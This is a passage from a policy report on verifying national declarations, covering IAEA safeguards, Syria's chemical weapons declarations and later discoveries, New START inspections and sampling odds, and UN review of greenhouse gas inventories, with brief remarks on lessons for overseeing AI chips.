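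A finding of "no sign of undeclared material" is much more reassuring if the agency has spent years looking in the right places. The agency therefore often takes several years of evaluation before first drawing this conclusion, and it reconsiders it every year. The conclusion covers only nuclear material and related activities, so a team designing the non-nuclear parts of a bomb on computers might leave nothing for safeguards inspectors to find.

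The larger problem is that states can choose whether to join. A government with a secret programme has good reason to stay out, while one with nothing to hide may welcome the chance to prove it. The 75 states were therefore probably less likely to be cheating than the others before any inspector arrived, and their good results do not show that the protocol would catch a determined cheat. Staying out may arouse suspicion, but many states without a protocol have little or no nuclear industry and just haven't taken the time to adopt one. A state can also stop cooperating, as Iran did in February 2021 after applying the protocol provisionally.

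### Syria's declaration of 2013

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare and destroy all their chemical weapons. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria joined in September 2013 under the threat of American air strikes. A few weeks earlier, an attack with the nerve agent sarin had killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus.

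The first results provided strong verification for the weapons Syria had chosen to declare. Arms Control Today's *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* describes how an international operation removed 1,308 metric tons of chemical agents from the country while it was at war. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

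In 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to find out what was missing from Syria's declaration. The team questioned officials in Damascus, interviewed people who had worked in the programme, read whatever records Syria provided and took samples. This went further than an expert review, but the team depended on the Syrian government for almost all its evidence. For example, Syria said it had used up or converted about 2,000 chemical bombs before joining the convention. Without records or remains, the team could not tell whether this was true.

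Syria kept changing its account. It disclosed a ricin facility in 2014, and by 2021 it had amended its declaration 17 times. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) puts the total at 20 by October 2024. The OPCW team raised 26 issues from 2014 onwards and resolved only seven. It was still raising new ones in 2024, and the UK government's *OPCW 66th meeting of the Executive Council* reports that 19 were open that December. A few weeks earlier, Italy told the other members that the team's latest missions had found evidence of chemical agents that Syria had never declared.

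The government could also obstruct the questioning without formally refusing it. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) reports that in spring 2021 the OPCW proposed talks in Damascus for May. Syria did not reply until August, when it suggested October. It then refused a visa to a team member who had visited repeatedly over the previous seven years. The OPCW offered to receive a Syrian delegation at its headquarters for a few days instead, but warned that this could not replace work in Syria.

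Meanwhile, Syria continued to use chemical weapons, attacking Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017 and Douma with chlorine in 2018. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW compared sarin from Khan Shaykhun with samples of a key ingredient from Syria's declared stockpile, and found the same telltale impurities in both. By declaring part of its stockpile truthfully, Syria had unintentionally given investigators evidence that helped to show the rest of the declaration was false.

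In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, disclose where it had made and stored the ones used in three attacks in March 2017, and resolve the open issues with its original declaration. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended some of Syria's treaty rights, a mild penalty for a government fighting for survival. Harsher measures would have had to come from the Security Council, where Russia protected Syria and had vetoed the renewal of the joint UN-OPCW investigation in 2017.

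### What inspectors found after the government fell

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's head visited the new authorities in Damascus in February 2025, a trip that Global Issues' *Syria* (2025) describes as a reset. Inspectors began visiting suspected sites in March. The new government gave them full access to sites and staff, along with visas and escorts, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

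In May 2026, the OPCW reported that Syria had declared 26 locations and that more than 100 others may have been involved in chemical weapons work. Its teams had visited more than 20 locations by then and thought that Syria should perhaps have declared at least four of them. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. That month, inspectors also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites in the northern coastal and central parts of the country, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. UN Geneva (2026) reported that some of the rockets were the type used in the Ghouta attack.

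In June, Syria amended its declaration again, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two sites for storing what inspectors had found, according to the UN's transcript of a Security Council meeting, *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In July the Executive Council restored Syria's treaty rights. Al-Monitor's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria* (2026) quotes the OPCW crediting the new government's "concrete steps to cooperate". In August inspectors checked that the stocks matched the new declaration and watched the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014.

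In early November 2026, inspectors were still finding what they believed to be equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*. Later that month, Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta (2026) in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*.

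Abdulghany, who heads a Syrian human rights group, argues that the discoveries of May 2026 prove that the 2013 declaration was a deliberate fraud. It is hard to reach any other conclusion, because the Assad government left out working parts of its arsenal, which are harder to overlook than an old laboratory, and used sarin after declaring that it had given everything up. The documents may show who decided what to hide. Russia blames the OPCW's staff for the long dispute, and told the Security Council in September 2026 that they had politicized the open issues and dragged them out for more than ten years. The undeclared munitions are strong evidence that the staff were right to keep the issues open.

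Cooperation has not produced a complete declaration either. There were 19 unresolved issues in the spring of 2025 and still 19 in May 2026, because finding one weapon does not explain what happened to the rest. Evidence has also disappeared. Syria's army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders vanished from a site near Aleppo, and Israel bombed suspected weapons sites after Assad fell. The war between Iran, Israel and the United States also forced inspectors to leave for several weeks in March 2026. Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, quotes Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, as doubting that there will ever be a "100-percent accurate declaration". The remaining gaps seem to result more from lost knowledge and a shortage of equipment and trained people than from deception, so money and technical help can be useful in ways they could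 not have been under Assad.

### What ten years of questions achieved

The assessment team's clearest success was refusing to accept Syria's declaration. Even after the removal of 1,308 tons of chemicals, the OPCW told governments year after year that the declaration was not accurate and complete, which kept them from giving Syria the undeserved "clean bill of health" that UNIDIR warned about.

Questioning also produced information. Syria would probably not have made most of its 20 amendments if nobody had confronted it with contradictions, and each new version gave the team more statements to test. When the country opened up, the list of issues and the earlier samples gave inspectors a starting point. But the number of amendments was a poor measure of progress, because a government can admit to what inspectors have already found and keep hiding the rest. A steady stream of small corrections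 may even look like good faith.

While Assad's government withheld cooperation, the team could not search places it did not know about, make officials tell the truth or secure the archives. It also didn't stop the chemical attacks. Inspectors made more progress once new authorities controlled the evidence. Within about 14 months of their first visits under those authorities, they had found weapons that a decade of questioning had not uncovered. By June 2026 Syria had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, as Flatoff reports. By September it had arrested 18 former officials linked to the programme, according to Rudaw.

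Something similar happened in Romania in 1992, when the government that had replaced the communist regime invited the IAEA to carry out a special inspection and reveal the old regime's undeclared plutonium experiment. It is encouraging that inspectors can do this with a willing host, but no oversight system can count on a change of government.

### The inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections, a procedure meant for states like Assad's Syria. Any member can demand an inspection of any place on another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state may protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment, but it must let inspectors inside the site's perimeter within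 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and the target might retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. The government can also delay access for up to four and a half days after inspectors arrive in the country, which may be long enough to move the evidence. If inspectors then found nothing, the accuser would be embarrassed and the accused could claim to be innocent. In Syria, a challenge inspection would have added little legal authority anyway, because a special decision in 2013 already allowed inspectors to visit sites that other members identified. The Syrian government still controlled the inspectors' visas, roads and safety.

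The possibility of a challenge inspection may deter some cheating, though the record would not show this. But each year without one gives a potential violator more reason to think it will never face one. The extra visits under the nuclear agency's Additional Protocol avoid much of this problem. Inspectors make them regularly in states that nobody suspects, so a request is not an accusation and nobody is embarrassed if a visit finds nothing. This is a reason to give an AI inspectorate routine access.

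## New START: declarations matched by inspections and satellites

The New START agreement on long-range nuclear arms (*Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*) took effect in February 2011. It gave American and Russian inspectors the right to visit each other's nuclear bases and check what the two governments had declared about their weapons. They did so routinely for most of the 2010s, and few self-reported numbers have ever been checked so thoroughly.

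The treaty limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 missile launchers and bombers in total. The limit of 800 included launchers that were empty or under repair, so that neither side could keep a large reserve and load it quickly.

The earlier START I treaty of 1991 assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, regardless of how many it carried. Following this rule, the United States reported more than 5,900 deployed warheads in July 2009, when the Pentagon put the actual number below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START instead counted the warheads actually on each missile. The exception was bombers, which each counted as one warhead although they could carry 16 to 20, because both countries normally kept bomber weapons in storage and inspectors would have found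 none on the aircraft to count.

### Several sources for the same facts

Twice a year, each government gave the other its total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. A shared database listed the types and locations of both countries' missiles, launchers and bombers. Between updates, the governments notified each other of changes, such as a missile going into storage. Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its Votkinsk factory, so American satellite operators knew when to look (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*, 2026).

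Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the owner gave every missile and bomber a permanent serial number, or "unique identifier", which inspectors could read on site. If they found a missile whose number was missing from the database or listed at another base, the owner would have to explain the discrepancy.

Both countries also watched each other with satellites and other intelligence equipment, which arms control treaties call "national technical means". New START banned interfering with these systems or hiding weapons from them, though the ban on hiding weapons had some exceptions for shelters and normal practices at missile bases. Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges.

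To go undetected, a false declaration therefore had to agree with a lot of other evidence. For example, if Russia had kept a missile that it had declared destroyed, it would have had to hide the missile from satellites and keep it away from every site that inspectors might visit.

However, the declarations covered only what the treaty limited. Neither country had to report stored warheads or shorter-range nuclear weapons, so even a complete and accurate declaration left out much of the country's arsenal.

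### Inside one inspection

An inspection team flew to an agreed airport and, within four hours of landing, named the base it wanted to see. The base then had an hour to stop moving missiles and any vehicle or container large enough to hide one. When the inspectors arrived, their escort gave them a written list of how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried. The team leader chose a missile to inspect only after receiving this list.

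Suppose the list gave four warheads for the chosen missile. Its crew would expose the front section, where each warhead sits in its own cone-shaped reentry vehicle. They could cover the cones to protect design secrets, but the inspectors could examine the covers beforehand and had to be able to count the cones. A count of four would confirm the entry, while a count of five would show that Russia or the United States had given its rival a false number in writing.

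The team could also choose a launcher that the base had declared empty and look inside. Much of the equipment was basic, such as tape measures, torches and tamper-proof seals. The host supplied the camera and took the photographs, but the inspectors agreed the angle and checked the prints.

The order of these steps mattered because if staff at the base had known which missile the inspectors would choose before writing the list, they could have told the truth about that missile and lied about the rest.

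### How ten missiles can test three hundred

Imagine a country with 300 deployed missiles that has understated the warheads on some of them. If f is the share of false entries and inspectors choose n missiles at random, the chance that they find at least one false entry is about

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

| False entries | Chance after 1 inspection | After 10 (one year) | After 30 (three years) |
|---|---|---|---|
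| 3 (1%) | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 15 (5%) | 5% | 40% | 79% |
| 30 (10%) | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 60 (20%) | 20% | 89% | More than 99% |

These figures assume that the false entries stay in place and that all ten yearly inspections go to missile or submarine bases. In practice some went to bomber bases, which lowers the odds of detection. But inspectors did not have to choose sites at random, and a tip from intelligence could raise the odds.

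Inspecting ten missiles a year, about 3% of the force, would therefore probably expose a country that lied about a tenth of its missiles. Even with seven false entries, the chance of detection would exceed the 20% that made honesty the better choice in the earlier example. One extra warhead on each of seven missiles would be worth very little to a country that already had 1,550. To gain 150 warheads by adding three to a missile, it would have to falsify 50 entries, and would face an 84% chance of discovery within a year.

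Inspections that find nothing are also evidence that a declaration is honest. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance that the other side was lying about a tenth of its missiles could lower that estimate to about 1% after three years of such inspections.

The calculation covers only missiles on the list. To find unlisted missiles, each side depended more on satellites, serial numbers and searches of sites where weapons were not supposed to be.

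### Nine years of full use

The United States and Russia each used all 18 of their annual inspections in each of the treaty's first nine years, and each made two more in early 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). That makes 328 inspections in all. The two countries had also exchanged 19,852 notifications by April 2020, or about six a day. Inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

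The US government certified that Russia was complying in 2020, and as of early 2022 it had never publicly questioned Russia's compliance. It had privately raised questions about how Russia was carrying out the treaty, some of them in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year. The biological weapons treaty has no comparable routine.

Russia also complained about how the United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and B-52 bombers so that they no longer counted toward the treaty's limits. It said it could not confirm that the changes were permanent. The treaty entitled Russia to a demonstration of the conversions but not to a different conversion method, and the dispute was still open when the two countries extended the treaty in 2021. Russia had a point about the launch tubes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes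 that the United States can reopen them, although the work would probably take months or years, and that Congress provided $62 million for this work in 2025.

American critics thought the checks were too weak. START had allowed inspectors to stay permanently outside the Votkinsk factory and had required both sides to share much more data from missile tests. The Obama administration replied that New START had different limits and needed less monitoring. It judged the checks by whether the United States would discover serious cheating early enough to respond, and did not promise to catch every violation. Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the Senate in 2010 that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating". The inspection calculations support his claim in the case of extra warheads on declared missiles.

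### Why the numbers could be checked

The treaty dealt with a few hundred large objects, whereas the chips used to train AI are far smaller and more numerous. A missile silo cannot move, a submarine has to return to port, and two officials inspecting the same missile can agree on how many warhead cones it carries. The negotiators also defined missiles, launchers and warheads in great detail, which left less room for honest disagreement.

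Each government wanted to know about the other's weapons and had to open its own bases in return. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2012 that one side's inspections often followed the other's within days. If Russia shut out American inspectors, it could expect to lose access to American bases, whereas the OPCW had no comparable access to withhold from Assad's Syria.

Both countries also had powerful intelligence services that had watched each other's nuclear forces for decades, so either country risked being caught if it declared a false number. Most members of a worldwide treaty lack comparable intelligence capabilities.

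The public saw much less than the two governments did. The treaty kept serial numbers and exact coordinates secret. Each government could publish the other's totals, but it needed agreement to publish the details behind them. Everyone else had to rely on what the two governments said about each other.

### Confidence falls as the evidence stops

The United States and Russia paused inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access, and in November it called off a meeting of the treaty's commission, the Arms Control Association reported. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. He wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and France and Britain to join arms control talks.

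Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February 2023. The United States withheld its data update in March and its notifications from June. The prospect of losing information had encouraged both countries to cooperate for years, but once Russia accepted that loss, US retaliation only removed the information still being shared.

The State Department's yearly judgements became less certain. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service for 2020, Air & Space Forces Magazine for 2022, and the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) for 2024.

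| Year | What Russia provided | US judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Data and notifications, with inspections early in the year | Russia complied |
| 2022 | Data and notifications, but no inspections | Russia broke the inspection rules but was probably under 1,550 warheads at the end of the year |
| 2024 | No treaty data, notifications or inspections | No large-scale excess, but Russia may have gone slightly over 1,550 for part of the year |

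Russia had been close to the limit of 1,550 warheads in its last update, and ordinary maintenance could change the number quickly. Between March and September 2020, its declared total rose from 1,326 to 1,447, which one analyst attributed to repairs and upgrades. An old declaration therefore soon stopped being useful for judging whether Russia was just above or just below the limit.

American officials used satellites and other intelligence to judge that Russia may have exceeded the limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The State Department published no estimate of the excess and put further details in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot assess the judgement. Intelligence alone still gave officials "high confidence" that there had been no large build-up. They lacked the declared baseline and warhead counts that would have helped them detect small changes, but acknowledged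 that even these would not have removed all doubt.

Russia repeated in December 2024 that it would respect the limits, but it declined to discuss the American concerns and was no longer supporting its commitment with self-reports.

### After the treaty

In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year, without verification. Donald Trump told a reporter it sounded like "a good idea", but the United States gave no formal reply, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* reported. The US government wants a new agreement that includes China, which for now refuses to join disarmament talks.

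Little has happened since. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were holding no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). This statement of intent did not bring back declarations or inspections.

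The Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that the American public has also lost a source of information, because the government's duty to report to Congress each year on the treaty ended when the treaty did. Military planners now have more reason to assume the worst. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both deployed arsenals could nearly double if the two countries loaded every available warhead, although it considers that highly unlikely.

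Since inspectors are unlikely to return soon, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes a temporary agreement that would keep the old limits, resume notifications and use satellites for verification. Satellites could probably count silos, mobile launchers and bombers quite well. But they cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so both countries would again depend heavily on each other's declarations for that number.

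## National greenhouse gas inventories under expert review

Inspectors cannot count a country's carbon dioxide emissions the way they can count the warheads on a missile. Governments instead calculate their emissions from statistics such as fuel use and livestock numbers, and publish the results in a national greenhouse gas inventory. Industrialized countries file one every year under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992. Since the early 2000s, teams of foreign experts have regularly reviewed these inventories. The biological weapons declarations never received such review, so the climate record is a better guide to what expert review can achieve without inspections.

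### How a country calculates its emissions

Guidelines from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, start from a simple multiplication:

emissions = activity × emission factor

The activity is whatever causes the emissions, such as burning coal, and the emission factor is how much gas each unit of it releases. In 1990, for example, Greek power stations burned lignite, a soft brown coal, containing 288,585 terajoules of energy. Each terajoule released about 122 tonnes of carbon dioxide:

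288,585 × 122 ≈ 35.2 million tonnes

That one line made up almost a third of Greece's emissions. The rest of the inventory covers other energy use, industry, farming, waste, and forests and other land. A government can use an IPCC default for the emission factor or work out its own, for instance by analysing coal from its mines.

Every country fills in the same tables and has to enter a code wherever it has no number. In UNFCCC's *Report of the review of the initial report of Greece* (2007), the experts noticed that Greece had marked one kind of waste burning "not estimated" and told it to write "not occurring" if it burned no such waste. A government can still leave out a source by using the wrong code, but it has to make a false statement to do so, whereas on the biological weapons forms it could say nothing.

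### What the reviewers do

An inventory is due on 15 April, a little over 15 months after the end of the latest year it covers. The convention's secretariat first checks that it is complete and in the right format, and flags possible problems for the expert team. According to the UNFCCC's *Handbook for the Review of National Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, governments or international organizations nominate the experts, who must pass exams before their first review and act in a personal capacity. Each team has specialists for every sector and at least one generalist.

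The team spends about a week together, either in the country or at the secretariat in Bonn, where it usually handles several countries at once. It sends the government questions and studies the answers. Teemu Oinonen, one of the two lead reviewers for Greece, gave an example in *Introduction to the Initial Review Report of Greece* (2008). Greece's figures for clinker, the main ingredient of cement, seemed to shift to a new level between 1994 and 1995. The Greek staff explained why, and the reviewers found data from individual plants that confirmed the explanation. After the week, the team drafts a report, sends it to the government for comment, considers the reply and publishes a final version.

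These teams check whether the government followed the agreed methods and can often redo its arithmetic, but they do not measure emissions themselves. If the fuel statistics are wrong, an inventory can follow every rule and still give the wrong total. In GAO's *Climate Change* (2010), a report by the US Congress's auditors, experts called the review rigorous but said one of its limits was the lack of independent verification, because there were few independent statistics to compare with the inventories. Atmospheric measurements can sometimes reveal such errors, as they did for the industrial gases CFC-11 and HFC-23.

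Reviews also depend on money and volunteers. According to UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2023), the secretariat arranged individual reviews for 38 of 43 inventories in 2022 but only 10 of 43 in 2023. It invited 181 experts in 2023, and 51 declined, some because of workload or a lack of funding. Of the 38 review reports from 2022, 14 had not been published when the next inventories were due, so those governments could not use the final text to prepare them.

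### Greece: a rounding error and an expired contract

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 attached consequences to these reviews. It gave industrialized countries an emissions allowance for 2008 to 2012, based on what they had emitted in a base year, which was 1990 for most gases. Under a deal within the European Union, Greece could emit 25% more than in its base year. It reported base-year emissions equivalent to 111.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so its allowance for the five years was

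111.1 × 1.25 × 5 ≈ 694 million tonnes

Each extra tonne in the base year added 6.25 tonnes to the allowance, so governments had a reason to overstate their past emissions as well as understate their current ones.

Six experts, from Switzerland, Slovenia, Finland, China, Argentina and the Philippines, visited Athens in April 2007 and found six overestimates in the base year. The table draws on Oinonen's account of what raised their doubts.

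| Source of emissions | Reason for doubt | Cut (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrous oxide from coal and oil | Unclear emission factor, not in line with IPCC guidance | 2.0 |
| Domestic flights | Fuel figures did not fit flight statistics | 0.88 |
| Lignite power stations | Unexplained emission factor | 0.75 |
| Wood and other plant fuels in homes | The same consumption every year from 1990 to 2004 | 0.20 |
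| Lubricants in vehicles | Far higher, relative to fuel, than in other countries | 0.11 |
| Lignite used to make ammonia | Overstated consumption with poor documentation | 0.09 |

In some of these checks, the reviewers compared the inventory with flight records, other countries' inventories and statistics from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. They came close to verifying the inventory without measuring anything, but could do this only where other figures already existed.

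Greece's main power company had put the emission factor for lignite at 122 tonnes per terajoule. The inventory staff converted this to carbon content, rounded it and converted it back, which produced 122.17. Correcting the mistake lowered the emissions estimate by only 0.05 million tonnes. But Greece defended its number when asked for a revision, so the reviewers imposed an "adjustment", replacing its estimate with their own. The rules required them to multiply the corrected figure by 0.98, so that a country could not gain from a doubtful estimate. This safety margin lowered the estimate by another 0.70 million tonnes, 14 times as much as correcting the mistake did.

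The six adjustments together cut Greece's base-year emissions by 3.7% and its allowance by 25.4 million tonnes. Greece missed the deadline for accepting or rejecting them, which counted as acceptance. Under this system, a government that refused to correct a small error could lose much more than the error was worth, so it had good reason to cooperate.

All six errors favoured Greece, but this is weak evidence of cheating. Kyoto's adjustments were designed to correct only errors that favoured the country, so that countries would not benefit from poor estimates. The reviewers also suspected that Greece had underestimated methane from rubbish dumps since 1990. In the base year that error would have reduced Greece's allowance, and the reviewers only recommended a correction. A rounding mistake in a published calculation is also unlikely to be deliberate.

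More seriously, Greece might soon have nobody to prepare its inventory. The environment ministry had hired the National Observatory of Athens to do the work, and the contract ended in 2007. The reviewers asked to meet the ministry staff who were taking over, but no meeting took place. Energia.gr's *Greece Forgot About Kyoto for a Full Year* reported that the ministry did nothing to keep the work going and avoided saying who was in charge. The next inventory arrived in November 2007, seven months late.

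The reviewers referred the matter to Kyoto's compliance committee. In April 2008 its enforcement branch voted eight to one to suspend Greece from most of the protocol's emissions trading. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008) ordered Greece to submit, within three months, a plan for keeping its inventory system running when responsibilities changed hands. By then Greece had filed its 2008 inventory on time, but the branch ruled that this alone did not prove the system worked, and it wanted another team to visit.

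Greece regained its rights in November 2008. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) lists the changes Greece had made. A new contractor had a five-year agreement, ministry staff would work alongside it and learn how to compile the inventory, and substitutes would cover for people who left. The ministry would also keep an archive of all the data. The visiting reviewers found the 2008 inventory considerably better than earlier ones.

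This is good evidence that review with consequences can repair a reporting system. But the penalty was mild. Reuters' *Greece suspended from UN Kyoto carbon trading* noted that Greece had little need to buy emission credits and that its companies could still trade within the European Union. Greece had also begun fixing its system before the suspension took effect, so public embarrassment and the prospect of a ruling probably mattered more than the lost trading rights. The same approach might not work on a government that wanted its inventory to be inaccurate.

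### Did review change the numbers?

Tinus Pulles, a Dutch environmental scientist who had been a lead reviewer, tried to measure what all this work achieved. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, which trains people in emissions accounting, released his discussion paper, *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* (Pulles, 2016), in October 2016, and the journal *Carbon Management* published it the following year. He first estimated the effort involved by sending a questionnaire to about 200 reviewers and secretariat staff, of whom 46 replied. He estimated that a review in the country took about 150 working days in all, and one in Bonn took 83 per country. Reviewing some 40 countries took about 4,000 working days a year, a quarter of them by secretariat staff.

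He then looked at how the figures changed from one inventory to the next. Each new inventory also recalculates earlier years, so the inventories filed from 2010 to 2014 contained five estimates of every country's emissions in 2008. If reviewers had been finding important errors, the later estimates should have differed noticeably from the earlier ones.

Expert review hardly changed the emissions totals that countries reported. Excluding forests and other land use, most revisions to a sector's total were between 0.03% and 3%, with about as many increases as decreases. The changes showed no trend and stayed within the uncertainty that countries themselves reported, which is usually 3% to 8% for a national total. Pulles compared the review to "using a sledgehammer to crack a nut". He proposed that reviewers ignore any issue that would change a total by less than a third or a half of its uncertainty,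 if the country's reporting system was sound.

For land use, by contrast, some countries, including Germany and Australia, reported in one inventory that their land released carbon and in another that it absorbed carbon. Successive review teams accepted these reversals. Pulles blamed the IPCC's guidance, which he thought was either underdeveloped or open to different readings. Either way, the reviewers could confirm that a country had followed the guidance but could not tell which inventory was right.

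Pulles assumed that most revisions resulted from review, although countries also revise their estimates when they get new data. This assumption gives review too much credit, so dropping it would only strengthen his finding that review barely changed the totals. However, that finding doesn't mean review achieved little.

Pulles had no unreviewed group for comparison. If the prospect of review made governments more careful or deterred cheating, the reviewers would find little to correct. Pulles counted deterrence among the benefits and thought review had made inventories more transparent and complete. His data also started after several years of regular reviews, which may already have removed the worst errors.

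His test also treats a revision as unimportant if it falls within the uncertainty, even though correcting a known mistake improves an estimate when other uncertainties remain. Greece's six adjustments changed its total by only 3.7%, which is within the usual range of uncertainty, yet they were worth 25.4 million tonnes of allowances. Errors can also cancel out in a national total, such as an overestimate of methane from farms and an underestimate from waste.

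The stable figures do not prove that the inventories were accurate. Figures would remain stable if governments had been right from the start, but also if governments and their reviewers kept relying on the same faulty statistics. The study gives good reason to doubt that review made large corrections to the totals after 2010, but it cannot show how much error or cheating review prevented.

Practitioners are more positive. *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* (Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019), written by four veterans of the system, including Pulles, attributes "material improvements" in countries' reports directly to review. The four knew the process well, but their claim rests on their own experience, and they had helped build the system they were judging. The claim is compatible with the earlier paper, since a report can become clearer and fuller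 without its emissions total changing much.

Countries don't always act on reviewers' recommendations. By 2007 Greece had followed earlier advice to document its farming estimates better, but the review team had to repeat a 2005 request for a description of quality checks on the waste figures. Counting how often reviewers repeat a criticism of the same country would be a better test of their influence than the totals. *A fit for purpose approach for reporting and review* (Pulles and Hanle, 2023) suggests that each team trust its predecessors and concentrate on what has changed since the last review. This would save time, but if one team missed an error, later teams would be less likely to find it.

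### Uneven progress in developing countries

Developing countries long had looser reporting duties, and nobody reviewed their inventories until the 2010s. In 2010 GAO compared seven large industrialized emitters with seven large developing ones, including China, India and Brazil. It rated the industrialized countries' inventories as generally comparable and of high quality, and most of the others as dated and of lower quality. Review may explain part of this gap, but the industrialized countries were also mostly richer and had stricter reporting rules. GAO also relied on the review teams' own judgements for the industrialized group, so its comparison is not independent evidence that review worked.

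*National GHG inventory capacity in developing countries* (Umemiya and White, 2024) is the largest study of developing countries. It scored the quality of 369 inventories from 133 countries and each country's capacity to produce them. Roughly half of the countries improved between 1997 and 2019. Countries with greater capacity reported more promptly, accurately and consistently.

On average, these countries had filed fewer than three inventories each in 22 years, and most had never undergone reviews like the annual ones industrialized countries face. The study is therefore poor evidence about whether expert review works. It does show that two decades of international reporting didn't by itself enable every country to report well. The scores also measure the quality of reporting, so a country could improve its score without bringing its reported total closer to its true emissions.

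### China's missing coal

The biggest known correction to a country's emissions data came from a national economic census. In 2015 China's statistics bureau raised its figures for the country's coal use since 2000, by up to 17% for some years. It added about 600 million tonnes for 2012 alone, roughly 70% of what the United States burned in a year. The census had found fuel use that the bureau's regular surveys had missed, much of it at small companies and factories.

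Researchers had already pointed out in 2012 that China's provincial energy statistics together implied 1.4 billion tonnes more carbon dioxide emissions in 2010 than the national statistics did. Another team tested coal from Chinese mines and reported in 2015 that it contained much less carbon per tonne than the IPCC's default emission factor implied. Anyone who combined the old national statistics with the default factor would have missed some of the coal and overestimated the emissions from the rest.

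At the national level, the undercount looks much more like error than strategy. The bureau ran the census and published the embarrassing result itself. The revision also raised the figures for 2005, the base year of China's climate target, as well as for later years, so it did not obviously make the target easier to meet. But an honest national office can publish a false total if the people who supply its data lie, and some of the errors may have begun that way. Owners of small mines that the central government had ordered to close had reason to hide their output, and provincial officials had reason to exaggerate economic growth.

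Expert review played no part in the discovery. A review team that accepted the national fuel statistics and checked only the methods would have missed the problem. If the team had compared those statistics with the provinces' figures, as the reviewers in Athens compared fuel use with flight records, it might have noticed an error but could not have determined which figures were right.

### Reporting under the Paris Agreement

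The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended regular reporting and review to nearly every country. Its members must file a "biennial transparency report" every two years, with an emissions inventory and an account of progress towards their climate targets. The poorest countries and small island states may choose when and how much to report. The first reports were due by 31 December 2024.

Many of the first Biennial Transparency Reports under the Paris Agreement were late. *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025) counted 105 submissions by 27 February 2025, from an agreement with about 195 members. *Transparency Outlook* (Jigme, 2026), a presentation by a manager at the UNFCCC secretariat, put the total a year later at 129, including 87 from developing countries. By 5 June 2026 the number from developing countries had risen to 91.

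Reviews have taken longer still. Experts reviewed 50 reports in 2025, and the secretariat planned 32 more reviews for the first quarter of 2026. UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* records that a team met in September 2025 to review China's first report. But by 31 May 2026 only 17 final review reports on developing countries' submissions had appeared (UNFCCC, 2026).

The shortage of reviewers was foreseeable. Hanle and colleagues calculated in 2019 that if every country reported on time, the system would need about three times as many experts as before and 98 secretariat staff to support them, up from about 25 at the time. They proposed paying the experts, at a cost of about $4 million a year. Countries' failure to report on time has spread out the work and, in a sense, kept the review system from being overwhelmed.

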